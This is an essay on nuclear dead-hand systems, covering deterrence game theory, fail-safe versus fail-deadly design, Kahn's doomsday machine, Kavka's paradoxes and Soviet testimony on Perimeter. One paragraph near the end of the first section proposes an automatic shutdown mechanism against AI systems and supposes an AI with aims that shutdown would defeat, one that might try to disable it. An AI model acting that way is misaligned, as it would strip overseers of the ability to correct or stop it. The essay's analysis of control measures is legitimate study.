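# Dead-hand systems: automatic retaliation after the loss of human decision-makers, and whether the idea could deter AI

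## What a dead hand is and the problem it answers

In nuclear strategy, a dead hand is an arrangement for carrying out retaliation after the leaders entitled to order it are dead or cut off from their forces. The best-known example is Perimeter, a backup system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War and that Russia still keeps. It sends launch orders from command missiles as they fly over the country. The press often calls Perimeter "the Dead Hand", but Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, considers that usage not quite correct. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), he applies the name to a whole approach to command in which Perimeter is one channel among many. The purest form of the idea is the doomsday machine, a hypothetical device that the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined in 1960. It would retaliate without any human choice, and nobody could call it off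 once it was set.

### Deterrence and the chain of command

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to inflict harm in return. The threat does nothing to make the act fail, so it can only work by influencing the other side's decision. An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) describes the aim as getting the enemy to decide that the risks and possible losses of a step exceed its gains.

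That reckoning fits in one line. Suppose a state would gain G by attacking, and retaliation would cost it C. Let p be the chance, in the would-be attacker's own estimate, that retaliation follows an attack, and let q be the chance that the same punishment falls on it even if it holds back. Attacking is then the worse choice when

(p − q) × C > G.

Strategists call p the credibility of the threat. A low q is the assurance, a believable promise that whoever complies will be spared. People tend to forget the assurance, but a state that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. With nuclear weapons, C is so large that p need not be close to 1. But p must still be above zero, which is hard to guarantee because the retaliation has to come from a country that has just absorbed a nuclear attack.

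In his 1961 budget message, quoted in the same essay, President Kennedy promised that enough retaliatory forces would survive a first strike and get through the enemy's defences. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had already explained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) why nobody should take this for granted. To deter an attack, he argued, a state must be able to strike back in spite of it, and owning many weapons does not guarantee that. He put the chance of any one of ten bombers at ten separate, well-sheltered bases surviving a heavy missile attack at about one in a million.

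Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate stably in peacetime at a bearable cost, with false alarms and accidents under control. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and communicate the decision. The weapons must have enough range to reach enemy territory, and they must penetrate its defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force has to clear all six, so strength at one does not make up for failure at another. If an arsenal is certain to survive but its leaders have only a one in ten chance of getting an order out, p is at most one in ten.

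Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. Submarines and airborne bombers survive well because the enemy cannot easily find them, but they have severe problems at the third hurdle because an enemy may jam long-distance messages or destroy the centres that send them.

A decapitation strike targets a country at that third hurdle, by trying to kill its leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026), a history of American nuclear command by a former US under secretary of defense, calls such a strike probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in a nuclear war. An attacker that cannot destroy every weapon in a large arsenal may still be able to destroy the means of firing them. Edelman quotes the political scientist John Steinbruner, who wrote in the early 1980s that "command vulnerability is the most significant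 problem of modern strategic forces."

Analysts disagree about how likely such a strike is to succeed. Edelman points to Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons, a possible Russian nuclear weapon in orbit, and China's 2021 test of a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit. Edelman grants that none of this proves an intention to attack, and cites the physicist James Acton, who thinks the threat to American command is manageable. A conventional war has since partly tested the idea. The opening American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a number of senior commanders. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) points out that the political system did not collapse. The strikes showed that an attacker could reach Iran's leaders, but because Iran had no nuclear arsenal, they did not test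 whether an attacker could also prevent a nuclear-armed state from ordering retaliation in the hours that matter.

### Three responses to the fear of decapitation

A state can begin by making its leaders harder to kill and its orders harder to block. Edelman recommends airborne command posts and regular, publicised exercises of the plans for keeping a government running. Such measures make it more likely, but not certain, that an order will get through. A state can respond to the remaining danger in three ways. It can fire before its leaders die, authorise others in advance to fire, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders.

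The first of these is launch on warning, in which the state fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed, so its leaders, weapons and communications are still intact. Strategic missiles fly for 15 to 30 minutes, and the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) concludes that leaders would have to decide within minutes, which makes this the riskiest option, vulnerable to malfunction, provocation and, increasingly, cyberattack. Leaders would also have to act on very little evidence, and nobody can reliably recall a missile in flight. Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, warns in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that a president acting in haste might order a response to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack, and proposes letting the president order a delayed response. Bruce Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020) went further, arguing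 that the United States should drop launch on warning altogether and build a command system robust enough to retaliate after an attack.

Pre-delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This removes the single point that a decapitation strike has to hit, but the state gives up central control for as long as the authority stands, even in peacetime. President Truman refused to pre-delegate because he feared that "some dashing lieutenant colonel" would decide when to drop a bomb, but President Eisenhower agreed to it. By the end of 1956, Edelman recounts, the first such order had gone to five senior commanders for use in air defence, and a second covered retaliation when a Soviet attack had made communication with the president impossible. Officials spent years on the wording because they saw the dangers, including unwanted escalation and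 alarm among allies.

With a dead hand, leaders don't have to rush the decision to launch or delegate launch authority in peacetime. They can choose to ride out an attack, absorbing it first and retaliating with what survives. On the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Podvig published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked on strategic programmes in the Soviet military-industrial commission. According to Khromov, retaliation after ride-out was the primary Soviet option, partly because it left more time to decide. On a warning of attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which would enable a later launch order but not itself order a launch. Nothing irreversible would follow until nuclear explosions on Soviet territory had confirmed the attack. Khromov's notes are one insider's recollection, but any leaders who trust that retaliation will come even if they die have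 less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

In exchange, the state gives up the judgement of the people entitled to decide when the decision is due. They have to decide in advance, before they have seen the attack. If an event they never considered meets the conditions they set, there may be nobody left with the authority to reconsider.

These responses overlap. The Soviet preliminary command, for instance, also authorised the military to launch under certain conditions, which made it a short-lived form of pre-delegation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect states that feel secure in their ability to strike back to see little reason for risky automation, and states that doubt this ability to accept more of it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, conclude that making arsenals better able to survive also makes dead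 hands less tempting.

### Who takes the last step

Dead hands differ in how much they leave to people, and the clearest way to sort them is by who or what takes the last step before launch.

A named successor is at one end of the range. If the president dies, the law or a standing order passes the office to the next person on a list, who then decides whether to retaliate. Few would call this a dead hand, though it meets the definition, and a human still makes the decision. Its weakness is that an attacker can read the list too. Edelman describes a decapitation attack as aimed at both the president and the designated successors.

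In an intermediate design, a machine uses sensors to look for signs of an attack, checks whether the link to the leadership still works, and, if the link is dead, transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes Perimeter this way, with authority passing to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The machine does not launch anything itself, but it bypasses the normal layers of command and gives the decision to someone who was not chosen for their judgement about starting or ending a war.

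In the most extreme design, the machine acts alone. Writers on the Soviet system distinguish an automated mode, in which a person takes the last step, from an automatic mode, in which the machine takes that step once its conditions are met.

Podvig doubts that this last distinction matters much. If an operator deep inside a mountain has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, it may not matter whether the operator turns it or the signal goes straight to the circuit. Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq support his view. American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues report that in both cases humans were "in the loop", meaning that the system could not fire without their consent. The crews trusted a false radar picture and gave that consent. Army investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine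 over one's own judgement, and found it throughout the Patriot units of the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interactions among many AI systems, adds that the crew that destroyed a British plane had a full minute to override the system.

The person at the end can still help by noticing that something is odd. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. But how much protection the person provides depends on whether they have the time, information and permission to refuse. Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier step, where people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

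### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A dead hand is related to a more familiar device, the dead man's switch in a train cab. The driver must keep a handle or pedal pressed while the train is moving. If the driver faints and lets go, the switch cuts the power and applies the brakes. A system like this, which stops when it loses contact with its controller, is called fail-safe.

A fail-deadly system responds to failure by striking. The US Strategic Air Command developed a fail-deadly switch for its nuclear bombers. Once armed, the switch would detonate the bombs on board if the aircraft fell below a chosen height, for example because the enemy had shot it down. Strategic Air Command also used a fail-safe procedure, which Wohlstetter describes: bombers took off on an alarm with orders to turn back unless they were told to continue. Under a dead hand, the absence of a message counts towards a launch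 instead.

A controller can go silent for many reasons. A driver may let go of the handle to pick up a dropped glove, and a command post may lose its link to the capital because a cable has failed. Any such switch can fail in two ways. It can fail to act when the controller is gone. This happened near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, when a train driver died of a heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. It can also produce a false trigger, acting when the event it was meant to answer has not happened.

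On a railway, a false trigger causes only an unplanned stop and some annoyed passengers, so engineers can make the switch more sensitive. Many modern trains sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake if the driver does not respond. A false trigger in a dead hand could start a nuclear war, so its designer has reason to make the switch less sensitive by adding conditions, such as requiring confirmed nuclear explosions as well as broken communications. But each added condition is one more thing that has to work during a real attack. Specialists call the general problem the always/never dilemma, because nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on a proper order and must never fire without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, judged it effectively impossible to satisfy both demands.

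False triggers also reduce the deterrence the device was meant to supply. In the inequality above, a dead hand raises p, since killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. If it is prone to error, it also raises q, because it may strike a state that has done nothing.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

A dead hand is a commitment, a step a state takes in advance that prevents it from backing down later or penalises it for doing so. Does this make retaliation more believable, and can a state gain that credibility while keeping the risk of a false trigger tolerable?

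*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats Perimeter as a warning about AI, where similarly inflexible commitments might bring short-term advantage or trust and then lead to escalation that nobody can stop. People could also use a dead hand against AI systems, by setting up a mechanism that would shut them down under set conditions, such as an attack on the people in charge of them, without a fresh human decision. Its builders would see the mechanism as a safety measure. For an AI system with aims that a shutdown would defeat, it might also work as a threat of punishment, provided the system could neither disable it nor expect to be shut down anyway. Could humans deter an AI with such a mechanism, and what would they risk by leaving the shutdown decision to a machine?

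## The theory of threats that no one can call off

A state that has lost its cities to a nuclear attack gains little by destroying the attacker's cities in return, because the threat of retaliation was meant to prevent an attack that has already happened. An enemy that foresees this may not take the threat seriously. Strategists call this the credibility problem, and a game with two moves is enough to illustrate it.

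### A game with two moves

One state chooses whether to attack. If it does, the other chooses whether to retaliate. Both know the payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| Outcome | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −110 |

The numbers are made up, but they reflect the real problem. The attacker gains if the victim doesn't retaliate. The victim suffers nearly all its losses before its turn, and it loses another 10 if it retaliates, perhaps because fallout drifts back or the attacker fires again.

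Game theorists solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move. After an attack, the victim gets −100 if it does nothing and −110 if it retaliates, so if it cares only about these payoffs, it does not retaliate. The attacker can predict this, so it expects +10 from attacking and 0 from peace, and it attacks. The victim ends up with −100 even though it had weapons that could have made the attack a disaster for the attacker.

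Herman Kahn thought a real president would face the same difficulty. John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's work, quotes him as arguing that a president whose anger had time to cool would realise that nothing could undo the damage, and might then think it more sensible to make the best of a bad situation than to take revenge.

Now suppose the victim no longer makes the last move. A device retaliates with probability r, and nobody can interfere with it. If the attacker knows r, its expected payoff from attacking is

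(1 − r) × 10 + r × (−100) = 10 − 110r.

This falls below 0, the payoff from peace, once r is greater than 10/110, or about 9%. Even a device that failed nine times in ten would therefore make attacking worse than peace.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) derived the general rule in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat works once its probability exceeds 1/(1 + X), where X is the target's loss if punished divided by its gain if not. Here X is 100/10, which gives 1/11 again. Wohlstetter quotes a similar intuition from Kahn, who suggested that the certainty of a small punishment might deter a criminal better, while a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better.

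### Kahn's doomsday machine

If about 9% is enough, a machine that retaliates with certainty is more than deterrence needs. Kahn imagined such a machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), partly to expose the thinking of people who treated nuclear war as automatic annihilation. He supposed that someone could build, for about $10 billion, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders might bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

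Kahn also wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on most of these. Nothing could be more frightening, and once the bombs have exploded nobody can stop the computer from responding. It would have cost $10 billion, about a fifth of the roughly $50 billion that Schelling gave a few years later for one year of American defence spending. Apart from the possibility of coding errors, which he called an important technical consideration, Kahn thought the machine seemed the ideal deterrent to a direct attack.

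Kahn rejected the machine because it was not controllable enough. Even a machine that made deterrence as reliable as possible could fail, and a failure would kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. He did not think that giving leaders the trigger instead of a computer would solve this. He doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine.

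Kahn's variations on the design show how the problem grows when the machine has more to do. In the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", the computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union violated a published criminal code. Kahn expected the Soviets to hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side's machine.

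Kahn's "Homicide Pact Machine" would automatically destroy both countries, rather than the world, if deterrence failed. He thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form, and he worried that people no longer found the idea bizarre. A dead hand attached to an ordinary missile force is closer to this design than to the doomsday machine.

### Commitment, chance and assurance

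Schelling's theory explains both why someone might want such a machine and why a less certain threat could be better. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy might have kept advancing if it believed the army would run, but now the army can only fight, so the enemy has to decide whether it wants a battle. By giving up the option to retreat, the army has left the enemy with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid one.

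A dead hand commits a state to retaliate by removing the option of mercy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply this logic to modern automation in *Out of the Loop*. A computer does not take into account that using nuclear weapons would be irrational or enormously costly unless someone programs it to, so leaders who activate an automatic system can commit themselves more firmly than leaders who keep the choice. This is a claim about what an adversary should believe, and Schwartz and Horowitz tested it in surveys.

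The strongest available commitment is not always the best choice. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, however large it is, but threats can fail for reasons unrelated to their size. Schelling gives several examples: the threatener may misjudge what the adversary wants, the message may not arrive, or the adversary may already have committed itself to the forbidden act.

Suppose that retaliation in the same game destroys everyone, giving each side −10,000, and that there is a 1% chance the attack will come whatever the victim threatens. If the machine always works, the victim's expected payoff is −100, the same as suffering a certain attack with no machine. If the machine works only once in 500 attempts, the expected payoff is about −1.2. The attacker would still be better off at peace, because the chance of retaliation needed to deter it has dropped to about one in a thousand.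 In this example, the weaker machine deters every attacker that the stronger one would, at a small fraction of the risk.

Schelling calls this a fractional threat. He adds that a threat might be carried out by accident, which gives the threatener another reason to make it no larger than necessary.

A government is unlikely to build a machine that starts a nuclear war at random, but Schelling thought that crises already created a similar risk. He called a threat based on this risk "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader cannot credibly threaten to choose mutual destruction, but can take a step, such as entering a limited war, that might lead to a larger war through panic, a false alarm or a misunderstanding that neither side fully controls. The adversary then has to judge how likely the conflict is to escalate, whatever the leader wants.

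Schelling compares American forces in Europe to a series of trip-wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so the probability of detonation rises as the enemy crosses more of them. Because detonation depends on chance, getting through one crisis unharmed is little evidence that the next will end the same way.

This is an answer to the credibility problem that needs no doomsday machine, but it exposes both sides to danger from the start of the crisis until one gives way. The size of the risk is also hard to know. In a reassessment of Schelling's idea, Pauly and McDermott argue that chance gives a state leverage through differences between individual leaders, including their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control. If so, the same crisis could carry quite different risks under different leaders, and an adversary can never be sure what the other side's leader is thinking.

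Either kind of threat still depends on assurance. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't." Suppose the attacker in the game expects to lose 50 if it waits, because it fears being struck first. Attacking still has an expected payoff of 10 − 110r, so waiting is now better only if r exceeds 6/11. If the attacker expects to lose more than 100 by waiting, even certain retaliation won't deter it.

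A machine that might strike an innocent state weakens the promise too. In the earlier inequality, (p − q) × C > G, the gain G is now 10 and C is 110, the drop from +10 to −100. The threat therefore deters only if an attack raises the chance of punishment by more than 1/11.

Schelling thought it was easier to assure an enemy that complying would keep it safe when a threat was meant to stop it from acting than when the threat was meant to make it act, which he called "compellence". A trip-wire marks the line that the enemy must not cross, and each day without retaliation confirms that staying behind it is safe. A compellent threat needs a deadline, a clear statement of how much is enough, and some reason to believe that further demands will not follow. A dead hand that retaliates for a nuclear attack has the simpler task, while Kahn's world-policing computer would have had to make all of its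 many rules clear.

### Secret machines and disclosed machines

An attacker acts on its own estimate of r. If it believes r is zero, it will attack even a state whose machine is certain to respond, so the victim's commitment fails to deter the attack and both sides end up in the bottom row of the table.

Stanley Kubrick built the ending of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) on this mistake. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, says in an account published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick took the name and concept of the doomsday machine from Kahn. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed the machine but has not yet told the world. An American commander sends bombers to attack without the president's permission, and a single nuclear bomb from one of them triggers the machine.

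Announcing the machine might not have saved the film's characters. Schelling wrote that arranging for automatic destruction would not even be crazy if the other side were certain to understand the consequences and keep control of itself. A publicly known machine could have given the American government a strong reason to restrain its commanders, but the man who sent the bombers was already acting outside its control. The real Soviet leadership also had to decide whether to disclose its system, and a 1985 memo proposed notifying the adversary.

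Once a threat has been disclosed, the adversary still has to believe that it is automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." According to Harriman, Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling granted that this might intimidate somebody, but he did not want the American government to depend on a similar ritual. He expected an adversary to suspect that leaders would reconsider at the last moment and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance".

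The owner of a machine also has a motive to lie about it. A fake machine deters as well as a real one if the attacker is equally convinced by it. The fake is also safer, because it cannot go off by accident and its owner avoids the extra loss of 10 if an attack comes anyway. A rational government might therefore announce a doomsday machine and leave it disconnected, and its adversary can work this out. Espionage could settle the question only if spies can tell a connected machine from a disconnected one.

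Schelling noted that the evidence needed to prove a threat may help the enemy defeat it. To show that a dead hand works, a state might have to reveal where its sensors are or how its launch orders travel. An attacker would then know what to destroy or jam.

An enemy that knows the trigger condition can stay just below it. If Kahn's computer waits for five explosions, the enemy might set off four. Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for taking steps too small to provoke the promised response. In *The Art of Commitment* he suggested that an occasional booby trap, placed at random, could make such probing less attractive. In a nuclear system, though, an unpredictable trigger would make an enemy less sure that good behaviour will keep it safe.

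### Can a good person intend to retaliate?

Besides lacking a reason to retaliate, the victim may have a moral reason not to, which makes it difficult even to form the intention. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), describes a nation that believes only a threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent a nuclear attack. The nation expects spies or leaks to expose a bluff, so it must intend to carry out the threat. But it also knows that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might end the human race.

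Kavka called cases like this Special Deterrent Situations and defined them strictly. An agent must reasonably and correctly believe all of the following:

- It probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act.
- This intention would very likely deter the act.
- The harm threatened is very large, and similar to or smaller than the harm prevented.
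- If the act happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

He then argued for three conclusions that most people would find absurd. First, it can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do. Second, a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, even though forming it is right. Third, such a person may therefore be right to try to corrupt themselves, for instance through a re-education programme, until they are willing to retaliate.

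The argument for the opening claim depends on the effects of a deterrent intention. Normally an intention matters because it leads to an act, so an intention to do wrong is itself wrong. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens. Kavka concluded that when an intention could save millions of lives in this way, its moral value could not depend on the intended act alone. A good person still has difficulty forming the intention, because they already see conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and promising to retaliate anyway does not remove those reasons.

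David Gauthier, another philosopher, tried to remove the conflict in a 1984 paper, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality", which dealt more with rational choice than with morality. MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs his reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized*. If intending to retaliate is the best way to avoid an attack, then forming the intention is rational. But a rational person cannot intend to do something irrational. Retaliation must therefore be rational too, even though it makes matters worse when the time comes. On this view, an act such as retaliating after a failed threat can be rational because it follows from a disposition that it was best to adopt.

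Mark Vorobej replied that the best policy changes once an attack has happened. A disposition to retaliate may prevent an attack, but afterwards there is nothing left to prevent, and the best disposition is not to retaliate. A rational person would switch, and because everyone can foresee this, the original intention was never credible.

Gauthier answered that the person had already considered the possibility of failure when choosing the policy, so reconsidering it would count the same harm twice. MacIntosh rejects this. When the person chose the policy, deterrence was still a possible benefit to set against the harm of retaliating, but after the attack only the harm remains. MacIntosh proposes instead that a rational person in this situation should change what they want, so that they prefer retaliation and can then carry it out rationally.

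David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka. He thought it could be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out, without contradiction, because these are two different acts. He also anticipated something like MacIntosh's solution. A person might implant a desire for revenge in themselves and then satisfy it, but if the desire conflicts with everything else they want, the act is rational only in a minimal sense.

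Gauthier later changed his position, acknowledging in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that his argument sometimes departed significantly from his earlier work, including the 1984 paper. MacIntosh later summarized the new view as being that people should not act on an intention when they expect to end up worse off than if they had never formed it. In the game, a victim that carries out a failed threat gets −110, but it would have got −100 if it had never made the threat. Under Gauthier's later view, it should therefore not retaliate.

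I find the objections to the 1984 argument convincing, and its author's retreat is telling.

### Handing the act to a machine

Kavka mentioned in passing that a defender whose threat is not credible can pass control to a "retaliation-agent", either a person known to be eager to punish the offence or a machine programmed to do so. Lewis also listed automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without forming an intention to retaliate, and held that the paradox does not arise if such a method is better than forming the intention.

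In terms of rational choice, the machine does what Gauthier wanted a person to do through reasoning alone. Nobody has to prefer −110 to −100 after the attack, because the only decision comes earlier, when switching the machine on can still prevent the attack. Vorobej's objection does not apply, because the machine cannot adopt a better policy once the bombs have fallen. MacIntosh considers treating a disposition as an irrevocable mechanism of this kind, like a deadman switch, and observes that building a machine can be rational whatever one thinks of the behaviour it causes. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour went further and argued that Gauthier's reasoning made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the retaliator would carry out its threats.

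The solution works only if nobody can intervene. If leaders can still reach an off switch after an attack, the last move in the game is their decision whether to use it. Switching the machine off gives −100 and letting it run gives −110, so the same backward reasoning gives the attacker as much reason to doubt the threat as before. An operator who must turn the final key faces the same choice. That operator might still retaliate out of anger, obedience or habit, and the required chance is only one in eleven. But the threat's credibility then depends on the operator's character, and the equipment only ensures that the operator gets to make the choice.

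A machine also changes the moral difficulty, because no good person has to form an intention that their conscience rules out or turn themselves into someone who wants revenge. But someone still has to switch it on, knowing that it may kill millions of innocent people in circumstances where they believe killing them would be wrong. Kavka distinguished between deliberately risking a death, as a driver does by speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, and risking becoming someone who kills deliberately. Switching on the machine looks more like the driver's choice, except that a death on the road would be an accident, while a dead hand that fires after a real attack is doing what its builders designed it to do.

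For anyone willing to weigh such risks, the paradox becomes a question about probabilities. Let b be the chance of an attack without the machine and d the chance with it, and assume that the machine always retaliates and never fires by mistake. The victim expects to lose 100b without it and 110d with it. A victim that counts only its own losses should switch the machine on if this cuts the chance of attack by more than one-eleventh. If it also counts the 100 lost on the other side, the total loss from an answered attack is 210, and the machine has to cut the chance by more than half. If the machine can fire by mistake, the cut has to be larger still. Someone who believes that it is always wrong to arrange the killing of innocent people will reject this calculation whatever the numbers.

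Leaders also have to decide whether to keep a dead hand after it is switched on, if they can still dismantle it in peacetime. Kavka argued that it might be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform if the agent's willingness to retaliate keeps the peace. Leaders who inherit a working dead hand face a similar choice. They may think their predecessors should never have built it but still fear that removing it would invite an attack.

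Lewis doubted that the paradox had much to do with real nuclear deterrence. It assumes that the victim knows retaliation would be useless, and he thought no commander could know that. After a large attack, a commander would have only a rough idea of what had exploded, what had survived and what the enemy could still fire. A counterattack might destroy unfired weapons or help to stop the war, or it might achieve nothing. Lewis believed that an intention to strike back only if it was right would provide "deterrence galore", because an enemy could never be confident of escaping retaliation.

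His argument considerably weakens the case for a machine when leaders are alive and able to choose. The game specifies the gap between −100 and −110, but in a war the victim would have to guess at it, and to be deterred the attacker needs to see only a modest chance that the victim will guess the other way. A machine would replace that judgement with conditions set in advance by someone who knew even less about the attack than Lewis's commander. The case for a dead hand is strongest for a state that expects its whole leadership to die before anyone can give an order, and his argument does little to reassure such a state.

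## Documents and testimony on the Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet planners in the 1970s feared that theirs was such a state. Much of what outsiders know about their thinking comes from interviews that BDM, an American defence contractor, held with retired Soviet generals, officials and weapons designers as the Cold War ended. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) compiled the records for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later published them. Its accompanying commentary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), notes that nearly every Soviet witness had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Satellite photographs had helped to persuade them, because American missile silos looked poorly protected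 and stood close together. The Soviet high command reasoned that anyone who left missiles so exposed must intend to fire them first.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operates the land-based missiles, was responsible for their control systems. He told the interviewers that his main aim was to be able to fire as soon as an enemy launch was detectable. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. By those figures, leaders could take ten minutes to decide and still order a launch in time.

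The calculations no longer held if warheads arrived sooner and killed the leaders. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department, believed that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe must be aimed at the leaders, because most Soviet missiles were out of their range. But the Pershings cannot have been the original reason for Perimeter, because its development began in 1974, nine years before they reached West Germany.

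Because Soviet command was centralised, an attacker who destroyed the top leadership and the central command post might have prevented any Soviet strike, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces. Safeguards against unauthorised launch had increased this danger. Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, from 1964 to 1990. He told Hines and colleagues that engineers first worked on those safeguards, then had to take up "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch.

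Even a leader who survived might have failed to act. Danilevich recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, would tremble when an exercise required him to make a decision about nuclear weapons. According to another account, he asked his defence minister during one such exercise in 1972 whether it was "definitely an exercise".

### From activation to launch

Perimeter works in stages, and a top leader must start them by issuing the preliminary command. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, only the supreme commander can do this. The command connects the links of the control network so that they can carry a launch order and its authorisation codes. A leader would normally wait for a report of incoming missiles, but could issue the command earlier if a crisis had put the forces on high alert. The Rocket Forces' command centre once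 sent a preliminary command by mistake.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the opening step differently. The General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and once it arrives the bunker can work without Moscow. If Blair was right, generals could arm the system without a politician. The Moscow Times reported that President Yeltsin could use the codes in his briefcase to order a strike on the condition that somebody verified that missiles were on their way.

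The next condition is that nuclear explosions have occurred on Soviet territory. Korobushin said the sensors would detect light, radioactivity and a sudden rise in air pressure, and other witnesses added seismic shock. Requiring several of these signs together should rule out most natural causes. But when the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set off the system, Korobushin replied only that it was not switched on.

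The equipment also checks for contact with the General Staff. The best-known description of this stage comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent 30 years in the Rocket Forces and on the General Staff and helped build Perimeter. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), an article in *Wired*, made his account famous. If the sensors have registered an explosion but the lines to the war room still work, a timer runs for between 15 minutes and an hour. If there is no further sign of attack in that time, the system shuts down, on the assumption that officials who could order a counterattack are still alive. If the lines are dead, authority to launch passes to the people in a protected bunker.

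Writers disagree about how many people that is. *The Dead Hand*, a history by the American journalist David Hoffman, puts three duty officers in a deep underground bunker shaped like a globe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the *Wired* article, wrote of a single man with a launch button, and Blair wrote of "a small team". The command post has its own authorisation codes, so whoever is on duty needs nothing more from the dead leaders.

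If the crew gives the order, the command missiles take off, each carrying a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. In flight they broadcast the launch order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Korobushin said that the command missiles' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against a little over 100 for ordinary Soviet silos, so they should outlast most of the weapons they are meant to launch. The first command missile was based in a silo. Mobile versions followed, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, and the military planned to receive the newest, Sirena-M, by 2025.

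Surviving silo missiles that receive the signal launch without any action by their crews, so no officer in the field can hesitate or refuse. Blair believed that missiles on trucks also launched this way. Podvig limits automatic launch to the silos. He thinks that mobile regiments, submarines and bombers receive the order in later versions of the system, but he does not suggest that their weapons launch on their own. On either account, only the people in the bunker can still decide to stop a strike after the preliminary command.

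### The exercise of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later reconstructed the event from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending the "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow region. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket, a modified SS-20 mobile missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a field of SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet missiles, in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 then launched from its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

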